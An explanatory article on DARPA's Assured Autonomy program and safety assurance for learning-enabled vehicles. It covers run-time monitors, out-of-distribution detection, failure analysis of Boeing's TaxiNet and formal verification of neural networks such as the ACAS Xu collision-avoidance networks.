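When designing a conventional vehicle, engineers test it or prove properties of a model of it. They use the results as evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Neema's central idea was that the same work on a learned component yields only "conditional evidence". A thousand good landings in clear daylight support only the claim that a runway detector works in clear daylight. An onboard system has to check that the conditions still apply, and when they don't, the claim can no longer be relied on.

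*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) applies this to a problem from the program. An underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and counts as safe if it will stay 10 to 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. A proof that its neural-network controller keeps it safe depends on assumptions about how the vehicle moves and what its sensors report. Monitors estimate during the dive whether those assumptions still hold.

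Neema divided the work into four technical areas. "Design for assurance" covered the modelling, proof and simulation tools that produce the conditional evidence. "Assurance monitoring and control" covered run-time monitors and learning methods that respect safety limits. "Dynamic assurance" covered assurance cases that a computer can re-evaluate during operation. "Integration and experimentation" covered the vehicles and problems that some organisations supplied for the others to work on.

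| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned components in the system | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Computing overhead of monitoring | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, as a share of the usual 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

### Vehicles and teams

The briefing used an autonomous ship as its example, but the teams worked on aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the main groups at the end of the first phase.

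| Platform | Evaluation team | Technology teams | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft on the ground | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Follow the centreline and avoid obstacles |
| Polaris MRZR, a military vehicle | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Autonomous underwater vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map |

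Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes another team, made up of the software company and four universities. That team planned to write its monitors in Copilot, a language Galois had created with NASA.

In a live exercise, Boeing's small test aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered around it. When Boeing's team obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped. HRL's vehicle used a learned component to sort laser measurements into ground and obstacles, and HRL's team had proved some mathematical properties of its method. DARPA reported these results as successes but gave no failure rates, so the published experiments are better evidence of how well the methods work.

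### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance lets a vehicle use a controller that nobody can fully verify. The vehicle also carries a simpler backup controller, and a switch selects which of the two controls the vehicle. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. ASTM International's standard F3269-17 describes such an arrangement for keeping the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft with "complex functions" within safe bounds. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applies the arrangement to the taxiing aircraft, with the neural network as the complex function.

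On each cycle, the network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image, and the steering follows that estimate. A run-time monitor checks whether the aircraft is safe, preferably using other information, such as satellite navigation. The switching rule keeps the network in control as long as the monitor's result is within a limit. Otherwise, a backup takes over, which here can be as simple as applying the brakes.

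The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, points 10° away from the runway's direction, takes one second to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². It rolls 5 metres before braking and 12.5 metres during braking, so it drifts sideways by

(5 + 12.5) × sin 10° ≈ 3.0 metres.

If the aircraft leaves the pavement at 10 metres from the centreline and can drift 3 metres after the switch acts, the switch must act by 7 metres, or by 6 if the monitor's estimate could be a metre out. At half the speed, the aircraft drifts only about 1 metre. Cofer's system therefore has a "slow" command between "normal" and "halt", which allows time for the network's and monitor's estimates to improve and avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

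According to Cofer, a monitor can check for inputs on which the network is known to do badly, unusual activity inside the network, or outputs that break a fixed rule. It can also check the state of the vehicle, such as its position on the runway, without examining the network. If the monitor, switch and backup are sound, unexpected behavior by the network should not endanger the aircraft.

### A monitor for unfamiliar images

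An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built one at Vanderbilt using conformal anomaly detection. Engineers first set aside a calibration set, which comes from the same conditions as the training images but plays no part in training. A scoring function then measures how strange each calibration image is compared with the training images. In operation, the monitor scores each new image in the same way and calculates

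p = (calibration images with an equal or higher score) / (all calibration images).

Suppose 3 of 100 calibration images score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 0.03, and with a threshold of 0.05 the monitor treats the new image as an anomaly. If the new image came from the same conditions as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 101. The chance that fewer than five calibration images match or exceed its score is 5/101, or just under 5%. The threshold therefore sets the rate of false alarms, whatever the scoring function, but it doesn't limit the rate of missed anomalies. A scoring function that assigned random numbers would have the same false-alarm rate, but it would flag anomalies no more often than normal images.

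A 5% false-alarm rate is also far too high for video, because at 20 images a second it means one false alarm every second on average. Lowering the threshold reduces the rate, but with n calibration images the rate cannot go below 1/(n + 1) unless the monitor never raises an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos had 2,040 calibration images, so their lowest achievable rate would be one false alarm every 102 seconds on average.

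They therefore combined several p-values into a running score called a martingale. In a simple version, each p-value multiplies the score by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Ten values of 0.01 in a row raise a score of 1 to nearly ten million, while ten values of 0.5 reduce it to about 0.03. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the score rarely becomes large.

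But successive video images are not independent. One of the two designs uses a network that compresses each image and reconstructs it several times, and it computes a p-value from the error in each reconstruction. The paper treats these p-values as independent, which is doubtful, since an image that is hard to reconstruct once will probably be hard to reconstruct ten times. In one ordinary test run, a speed-limit sign made images hard to reconstruct in this way. The other design combines p-values from the last few images, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that these may not be independent. They set the final alarm thresholds by experiment, so a guarantee like the 5% one does not apply to the alarm that the driver or vehicle would receive.

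The researchers tested the monitors on a simulated car that had to brake for a stationary one. They trained the car's distance-measuring network in light rain, with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20. The network's average error in ordinary tests was 0.56 metres. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The rain setting went above 20 in 92 of 200 runs, and the monitors detected the heavy rain every time. They raised at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs, and several monitor settings produced none. Detection took an average of 12 to 21 images, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second. A car at 90 km/h covers 15 to 26 metres in that time.

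With no misses in 92 independent runs, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, by the rule of three. The paper doesn't describe using separate runs to choose the thresholds, and the runs contained only one kind of unfamiliar condition. In another experiment, the researchers painted lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving network. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. An unfamiliar image is a reason for caution, but the network may still handle it correctly.

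### Searching for TaxiNet's failures

Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, was studied most closely. A network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

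Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for conditions in which the system failed. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not target conditions missing from those images. Their toolkit, VerifAI, chose the aircraft's starting position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain, then ran a flight simulator for 30 seconds. It also measured how close each run came to breaking the requirement, which can guide the search towards failures. The researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline because it could start up to 8 metres away and 30° off course.

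In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. These figures aren't estimates of the failure rate in service, since few pilots would begin taxiing from such positions. The runs were useful because the researchers could sort the failures by condition.

The aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. On clear days, it performed poorly at two or three in the afternoon, although the runway was bright, and it did better under heavy cloud. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the image shortly after noon. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

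They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering.

### What retraining changed

The researchers retrained the network on new images from the simulator, keeping the number of images the same.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
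|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of difficult parts of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The versions retrained on random and on evenly spread conditions had almost the same success rate, but the second left the runway about a sixth as often. This difference matters most for safety, and it would not have been visible from the success rate alone. Retraining also removed the dependence on time of day and cloud.

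The runway crossing was harder to fix. Training with extra images of the crossing usually kept the aircraft on the pavement, but the aircraft still strayed several metres from the centreline there and did worse on the rest of the runway. When the researchers instead continued training the network that had scored 82%, using 20% more images, all of the crossing, its score fell to 73%. Adding the same number of ordinary images raised the score from 82% to 85%. Fremont and colleagues say even the best version's 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not meant for deployment.

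### What monitoring changed

Cofer's team at Collins instead left the defects in. They used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then used one trained only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In each case the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

The preferred monitor tracked the aircraft's sideways position using satellite-navigation velocity. If that signal was missing or less accurate, a conventional image-processing program looked for the centreline. If both failed, an inertial monitor calculated the position from measured accelerations. This last method works only for short periods, because a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30. A separate monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and could let the aircraft resume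 after a stop. One program selected which monitor to use, and another ordered the aircraft to slow or halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with a proof that each was correct.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, measured how well a different monitor worked on the same kind of aircraft. The monitor calculates an "assurance measure", the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. It combines the current image, the network's latest estimates, the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier and a check for unusual images. It can also forecast about two seconds ahead. If the probability of being more than 2 metres off reaches 30%, the system rejects the claim that taxiing is safe. It tells the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop, depending on the risk of leaving the runway.

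| Network's training images | Test conditions | Violations recognised: network / monitor | Safe positions recognised: network / monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 100% / 80% |
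| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 100% / 98% |

In the fourth row, when the aircraft was more than 2 metres off, the network nearly always estimated that it was within the limit, and the monitor corrected almost all of these errors. But the monitor also rejected 20% of safe positions. If the aircraft were out of bounds 1% of the time, about 95% of the monitor's alarms would be false. The engineers chose the 30% threshold as a compromise because stopping on a runway that other aircraft need has its own risks. In the last row, the monitor still missed a fifth of the violations.

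### The underwater vehicle

A taxiing aircraft can stop as a backup, but an underwater vehicle with a failing thruster may need to keep moving. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Vanderbilt's researchers enabled a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters, to adapt to such a fault. A network compares the commands sent to the thrusters with their measured speeds and identifies which thruster has lost power and how much. The control program then reduces the opposite thruster's power to match if the fault is mild, or switches off both thrusters if it is severe.

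A wrong diagnosis could make the vehicle harder to control, so a conformal monitor checks each one. For every possible fault, it calculates how well the new measurements fit earlier examples, again as a p-value. The system acts only if the network's diagnosis scores well enough. On missions with sharp turns, which were harder than the training runs, the network alone was right 84% of the time. The monitor rejected 12.5% of all diagnoses but accepted 98% of the correct ones, and 94% of its decisions were right. About 5% of the diagnoses it accepted were still wrong. Rejecting a diagnosis is also risky, because the program then continues as if the thrusters were healthy.

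The researchers ran 60 missions with a thruster fault in one of the four horizontal thrusters. Without any adjustment, the vehicle failed to finish 27 of them. With the network, monitor and adjustment, it failed to finish 6. The average distance from the planned path, over all twenty kinds of fault in the published tables, fell from 5.75 metres to 2.0. (The paper gives a lower figure for the adjusted vehicle, apparently because it leaves out the two kinds of fault that still ended in failure.)

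In those six missions a rear thruster had dropped to 41% of its power. The network identified the fault correctly and the system responded within about two seconds, but the vehicle could not complete the course on the remaining thrusters. The weakness was in the backup, so better monitoring would not have helped. The missions were simulated, and the team left tests on the real vehicle for later work.

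### Assurance cases that change during a mission

An ordinary assurance case is a document for people to read, and its numbers are fixed at approval. A dynamic assurance case adds parts that a computer can update. Asaadi and colleagues revise the written argument only between missions. During a mission, only the argument's quantities, such as the probability of being near the centreline, change as the vehicle moves.

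Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, do this for collision risk. They start from a diagram that links a threat, such as a stopped car ahead, to a collision, with protective barriers in between. The collision rate is the rate of threats multiplied by the chance that each barrier fails. Suppose a car meets two obstacles a minute, its navigation network handles 90% of them and its emergency brake catches 95% of the rest. The estimated rate is

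2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01 collisions per minute.

If rain reduces the two barriers' success rates to 60% and 80%, the rate becomes 2 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.16. When the rate passes a set limit, the computer withdraws the claim that the risk is acceptable, and the car can stop. The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently once the conditions are known, the same assumption that makes redundant software hard to assess.

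The researchers compared these estimates with collisions in 608 simulated scenes. The changing estimate fitted the results clearly better than a single fixed rate, even though they had calculated the fixed rate from those same results. The changing estimate overestimated the danger in the worst conditions, above about one collision per minute. In a preliminary underwater run, the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25% when a thruster lost power and fell to 15% after the vehicle adjusted.

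The overhead was well above the program's 10% target. Calculating the risk took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs increased the car's processing time from 24 to 217 milliseconds per cycle and nearly doubled its use of graphics memory. One of Cai and Koutsoukos's monitors was faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per image, less than the network it was checking.

### Errors in the monitor

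A monitor is also software and needs assurance of its own. Several of the program's monitors contain learned components, which no reviewer can trace to a requirement either. Cai and Koutsoukos used neural networks to score images, and Asaadi and colleagues used 280 decision trees trained on about 37,000 images from the same runway environments. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest applying their own measures to the monitor, but they leave the assurance of its software to future work.

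Cofer avoids much of this problem by using conventional monitors and proving the switching logic correct, but asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they mostly can, since satellite navigation measures the aircraft's position and brakes stop it. Finding them is harder for a network that recognises pedestrians, because a conventional program that could reliably check its answers would make the network largely unnecessary. A radar that detects any object in the way may still provide a partial check.

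A conformal monitor can miss confident errors on familiar images because it checks only whether an image resembles earlier ones, not whether the network's answer is correct. If the training data had included many afternoon images labeled with the wrong positions, TaxiNet would have learned the mistake and the monitor would not have flagged similar images. A monitor of the aircraft's actual position could catch this error because it does not depend on the camera or the training data. Out-of-distribution monitors can therefore supplement independent checks on the vehicle but are a poor replacement for them.

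A monitor can still reduce the amount of testing needed if its errors are independent of the network's. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error in one run out of 1,000 and a monitor catches 99% of these. The combined failure rate is one in 100,000. Showing this directly would take 300,000 runs without a failure, but showing that the monitor misses no more than 1% takes 300 dangerous errors, all of them caught. Engineers can produce such errors in a simulator, as Fremont and colleagues did. The result is reliable only to the extent that the simulated errors resemble those that will occur in service, and the monitor may miss errors that nobody thought to simulate.

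### After the program

Neema's schedule ran from May 2018 to April 2022. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational test office dated 9 May, still described the program as current. DARPA's page gives no closing date. After the first phase, Neema said important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment.

The program's most tangible products are public tools, including VerifAI and Vanderbilt University's software for designing, training and monitoring learned components. Vanderbilt's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* also offers the complete underwater-vehicle software. TaxiNet's task became a standard test problem for other researchers. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), for example, tried to prove that an aircraft would stay on the runway. The program's most ambitious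 target was a thousandfold reduction in physical trials, but none of the experiments above measured such a reduction.

Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, credit the program with advancing formal methods and run-time monitoring. They add that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until researchers work out how such methods fit into ordinary systems engineering. Some of the program's researchers have continued its work. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect measurements from an autonomous taxiing system to the risk assessment in its safety case, so that engineers can revise the assessment as results come in. Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derives conditions on a network's outputs that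 would keep an aircraft safe, and uses them as run-time monitors.

The program's influence on standards and regulators is less clear. ASTM had published F3269 before the research began, so the program tested that approach rather than originating it. Cofer said the aim was to develop the standard until the FAA would let manufacturers change a complex function without recertifying the aircraft. That would remove one of the main costs of retraining, but it depends on the monitor and backup remaining adequate for every new version. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, assessed run-time assurance as one way to reduce risk. It still recommended new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring.

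## Mathematical proof about a trained network

Testing checks a network one input at a time, so even a very large test leaves many possible inputs unchecked. A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. An engineer gives it a frozen network, the region and the property that the output should have. The verifier then searches the region for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, the engineer can confirm the counterexample by running the network. If it proves that there is none, the property holds for the whole region. It may also run out of time without an answer.

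Unlike a statistical bound, such a proof involves no probability and does not depend on how often each input occurs in service. But it requires formulas for the input region and the property, which are much easier to write for a network that takes five numbers as input than for one that takes an image.

### A network with two nodes

Engineers call the activation function that replaces negative sums with zero a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A very small network might have one input x, two ReLU nodes and the output

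y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. The quickest check is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each node's output and adds the ranges. Each node's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it calculates each node's range separately.

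The verifier can instead split the problem by the sign of x:

- if x is between 0 and 1, the second node gives 0, so y = x ≤ 1;
- if x is between −1 and 0, the first node gives 0, so y = −x ≤ 1.

Within each case the network is a simple linear formula, and together the cases prove that y never exceeds 1. The requirement therefore holds.

Splitting becomes slow because each ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore first calculate bounds on each node's sum. If the bounds show that the sum is always positive or always negative in the region, that node needs no split. Fewer nodes need splitting in a smaller region, so it is usually easier to verify.

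Tighter bounds also reduce the need for splitting. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1 without any splitting. The leading verifiers calculate such lines for the whole network on graphics processors, and split only where the resulting bounds are too loose.

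*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so in the worst cases the running time of every known algorithm can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, to check an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance family for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu's lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, but 45 small networks could replace it using under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six layers. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use based on its previous advice and the time until the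 aircraft lose vertical separation.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. In the paper's worked example, Reluplex checks whether y can reach 0.5 in the two-node network above when x is between 0 and 1. It starts with every value at zero and sets y to 0.5. The first node must then output 0.5, so its input must be 0.5, and so must x, which is allowed. Reluplex repairs one broken relation at a time in this way, and in the experiments it split a node only after repairing it five times. After splitting about a tenth of the nodes, it could often resolve the rest without splitting them.

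The researchers checked ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4: with an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
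| 5: for a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10: the advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |
| 7: with large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8: with large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

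A verifier can show that a network violates a property, but people have to decide which of the two is wrong. For property 8, the counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had already revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the researchers decided that the networks were acceptable and the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away.

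These checks are now quick. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 checks of the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three of the thirteen tools settled all of them, proving 139 and refuting 47. PyRAT, a French tool, proved property 1 for all 45 networks in under three seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex took hours per network on average to check the same property and could not settle it for four networks. Faster hardware accounts for some of the gain.

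### A network that had already flown

The ACAS Xu networks imitate a table of correct answers. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, examined a network that was instead trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with penalties for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft and rewards for returning to its route. It had two hidden layers of 64 nodes and controlled only the direction of flight. Engineers had already flown it in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft.

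The team used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Marabou accepts only linear conditions on inputs and outputs, whereas the distance between two aircraft changes at the rate

v₂ cos α − v₁ cos φ,

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the controlled aircraft and the intruder, and φ and α are the angles between their headings and the line joining them. The researchers got around this by assuming equal speeds. For angles between 0 and 180°, the gap then shrinks exactly when φ is smaller than α, and Marabou can compare two angles.

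They looked at the moment the intruder is exactly 2,000 metres away. The aircraft can turn by at most 3° in the one-second step, so they considered only headings within 3° of each other, where the right turn could still keep the gap from shrinking. They sampled intruder directions from 0 to 180° and found a violation for each. They think the simulator rarely produced these situations during training, so the network had little chance to learn them.

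The team also wrote down what a sensible pilot would do in six typical encounters, and the network violated these expectations in five of them. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an expected behaviour that Marabou did confirm: when the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns away. At one of five other points tested, changing the inputs by 0.02 on their normalised scales switched the network's output from a strong left turn to a right turn. Sensor noise could make an aircraft near that point swing back and forth.

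Several of these failures occur in ordinary encounters, and a verifier can find them without anyone guessing the exact speeds and angles. Liu and colleagues suggest using the counterexamples as further training data, since the correct response to each is usually clear.

### How far verifiers reach in 2026

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper in favour of statistical certification, argues that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, which would exclude modern networks. The competition results show that this is not true in general. The table gives the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on networks related to aviation, driving or camera images.

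| Network | What the tool checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | The ten properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | Effects of changed sensor readings; expected ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller with an image generator | Steering stays close to a linear formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
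| Small object detector | At least one box still identifies the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object classifiers | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Small changes to every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG16 has 138 million weights, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the verifier checked VGG16 only in small neighbourhoods of particular images, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover whole classes of encounter. Nobody can yet prove much about a large network over its whole operating domain.

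The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for carmakers. The best of the three classifiers identified over 96% of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved a robustness property for any of them. These networks may be unusually fragile because they store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory, and the test used only three images per network.

### What a proof about pixels leaves out

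Most proofs about image-processing networks concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if its answer stays the same whenever each pixel changes by no more than a set amount δ. This property is easy to write as a formula, and it addresses the finding that imperceptible changes can fool a network. However, it doesn't require the answer to be correct. A detector that reports a runway in the centre of every image is robust. If a network mistakes a taxiway for a runway in one image, a proof of robustness at that image shows that it will make the same mistake on every image within δ of it.

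Developers can combine the two by counting only test images that the network classifies correctly and robustly. Ladner and colleagues report such figures for networks trained to be easy to verify, using a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When each pixel could change by 2 parts in 255, one network classified 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66%. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255, was much less accurate. It classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35%.

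The image changes that matter in flight are also rarely small changes to independent pixels. Moving a camera slightly can turn a dark pixel at the edge of a runway into a bright one. The indoor classifiers were checked for camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft approaching at 60 metres per second, with a camera taking ten frames a second, moves 6 metres between frames. Covering that distance would take about 300,000 such ranges of movement, end to end.

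Formal analysis is difficult here because nobody can write a formula for "this image contains a runway". The low-level requirements could not be written for the same reason. Since formal analysis does not apply directly to a network that locates points on a runway, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) examines the network's internal representations instead.

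One way around the difficulty is to put a model of the camera in front of the network. The taxiing benchmark, which comes from the earlier attempt to prove that an aircraft would stay on the runway, joins an image generator to the controller. The combined network takes four numbers instead of thousands of pixels: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that vary the scene. A verifier can then search the region of inputs where the aircraft is within 5 metres of the centreline, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 checks. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) applies a geometric form of the idea to estimating position and orientation from images.

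These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the region. If the generator never learned to produce a crossing runway or the aircraft's own shadow, both of which caused TaxiNet to fail, the proof does not cover them. Because the proof relies on the generator as a model of the camera, engineers still need statistical evidence that real images resemble generated ones.

### Proofs about whole encounters

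Proving a property of one piece of advice does not prove that two aircraft will miss each other. Properties 3 and 4 rule out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, but they permit a turn in the wrong direction. Each piece of advice also changes the geometry of the encounter and determines which network gives the next advice. Researchers had usually checked the networks in isolation, so Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed the whole loop of advice and aircraft motion as a benchmark in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*.

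Closed-loop verification starts from a set of possible positions and calculates all the advice that the network could give anywhere in the set. It then calculates where the aircraft could move under that advice, which gives a new set, and repeats these steps until the encounter ends. If no set contains a collision, then no encounter that starts in the first set ends in one. The calculated sets have to be slightly larger than the true ones so that they leave out no possible position, and this excess can build up from step to step until the result is no longer useful.

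The method has produced results for ACAS Xu that appear opposite but are compatible. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) covers the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude, including the switching between them, and guarantees safety in every scenario proposed. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) cites a 2022 paper that worked backwards from unsafe states and whose title describes the early ACAS Xu networks as "unsafe". A forward proof covers only the starting positions chosen for it, so a backward search can still find dangerous starting positions outside that set.

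The backward search suits certification better, because an authority wants to know about the whole operating domain. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* takes a related approach. It first identifies the critical states, where the choice of action determines whether the aircraft will be safe later, and then checks the network exhaustively on them. This guarantees safety over a large part of the domain. All of these results also assume that the aircraft move as the equations describe.

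### Errors in the arithmetic and in the verifier

Verifiers mostly treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but flight computers round numbers. A network proved to satisfy a property can therefore violate it slightly in the aircraft. The competition organisers ran into this problem when tools disagreed, and they now run each counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

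A margin between the proven bound and the required limit deals with most of the rounding problem. The two-node network's output had to stay below 1.5, and the proof showed that it stays below 1, so rounding errors of up to 0.5 in the output would not break the limit. Engineers would have to bound the rounding error on the flight computer separately. They should also run the verifier on the converted network as well as the original.

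Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, and its developers stated that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee a correct result. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, many of them due to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. The overall winner gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck came second and gave none. Two researchers produced it in two months, with an AI model writing most of the code.

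A verifier's claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check than a counterexample. To make the claim checkable, the verifier can produce a proof certificate that lists its cases and the bounds that settle each one. For the two-node network, the certificate would be the two lines about the sign of x. A much simpler program can then check the certificate, so the authority needs to trust only that program, not the verifier. Katz and colleagues proposed externally checkable proofs in 2017, and requiring them remains a longer-term goal of the competition.

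### What such proofs could support in an application

EASA lists robustness and the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges its concept paper addresses. Proofs are well suited to both. Structural coverage used to expose unintended behaviour, and a verifier can do part of this by searching a region of inputs for outputs that no requirement allows. EASA expects research and certification projects to fill in the means of compliance.

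EASA carried out one such project, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), with Collins Aerospace, which had also worked on verification in DARPA's program. According to Cofer, their 2023 report proposed formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for a set of key objectives. EASA and Collins demonstrated the methods on the network that estimates a part's remaining life. They checked its stability, robustness and monotonicity, which here means that the estimate moves in the expected direction as a reading changes. Monotonicity is useful to check because engineers can justify it from physics without knowing the right answer for any particular input.

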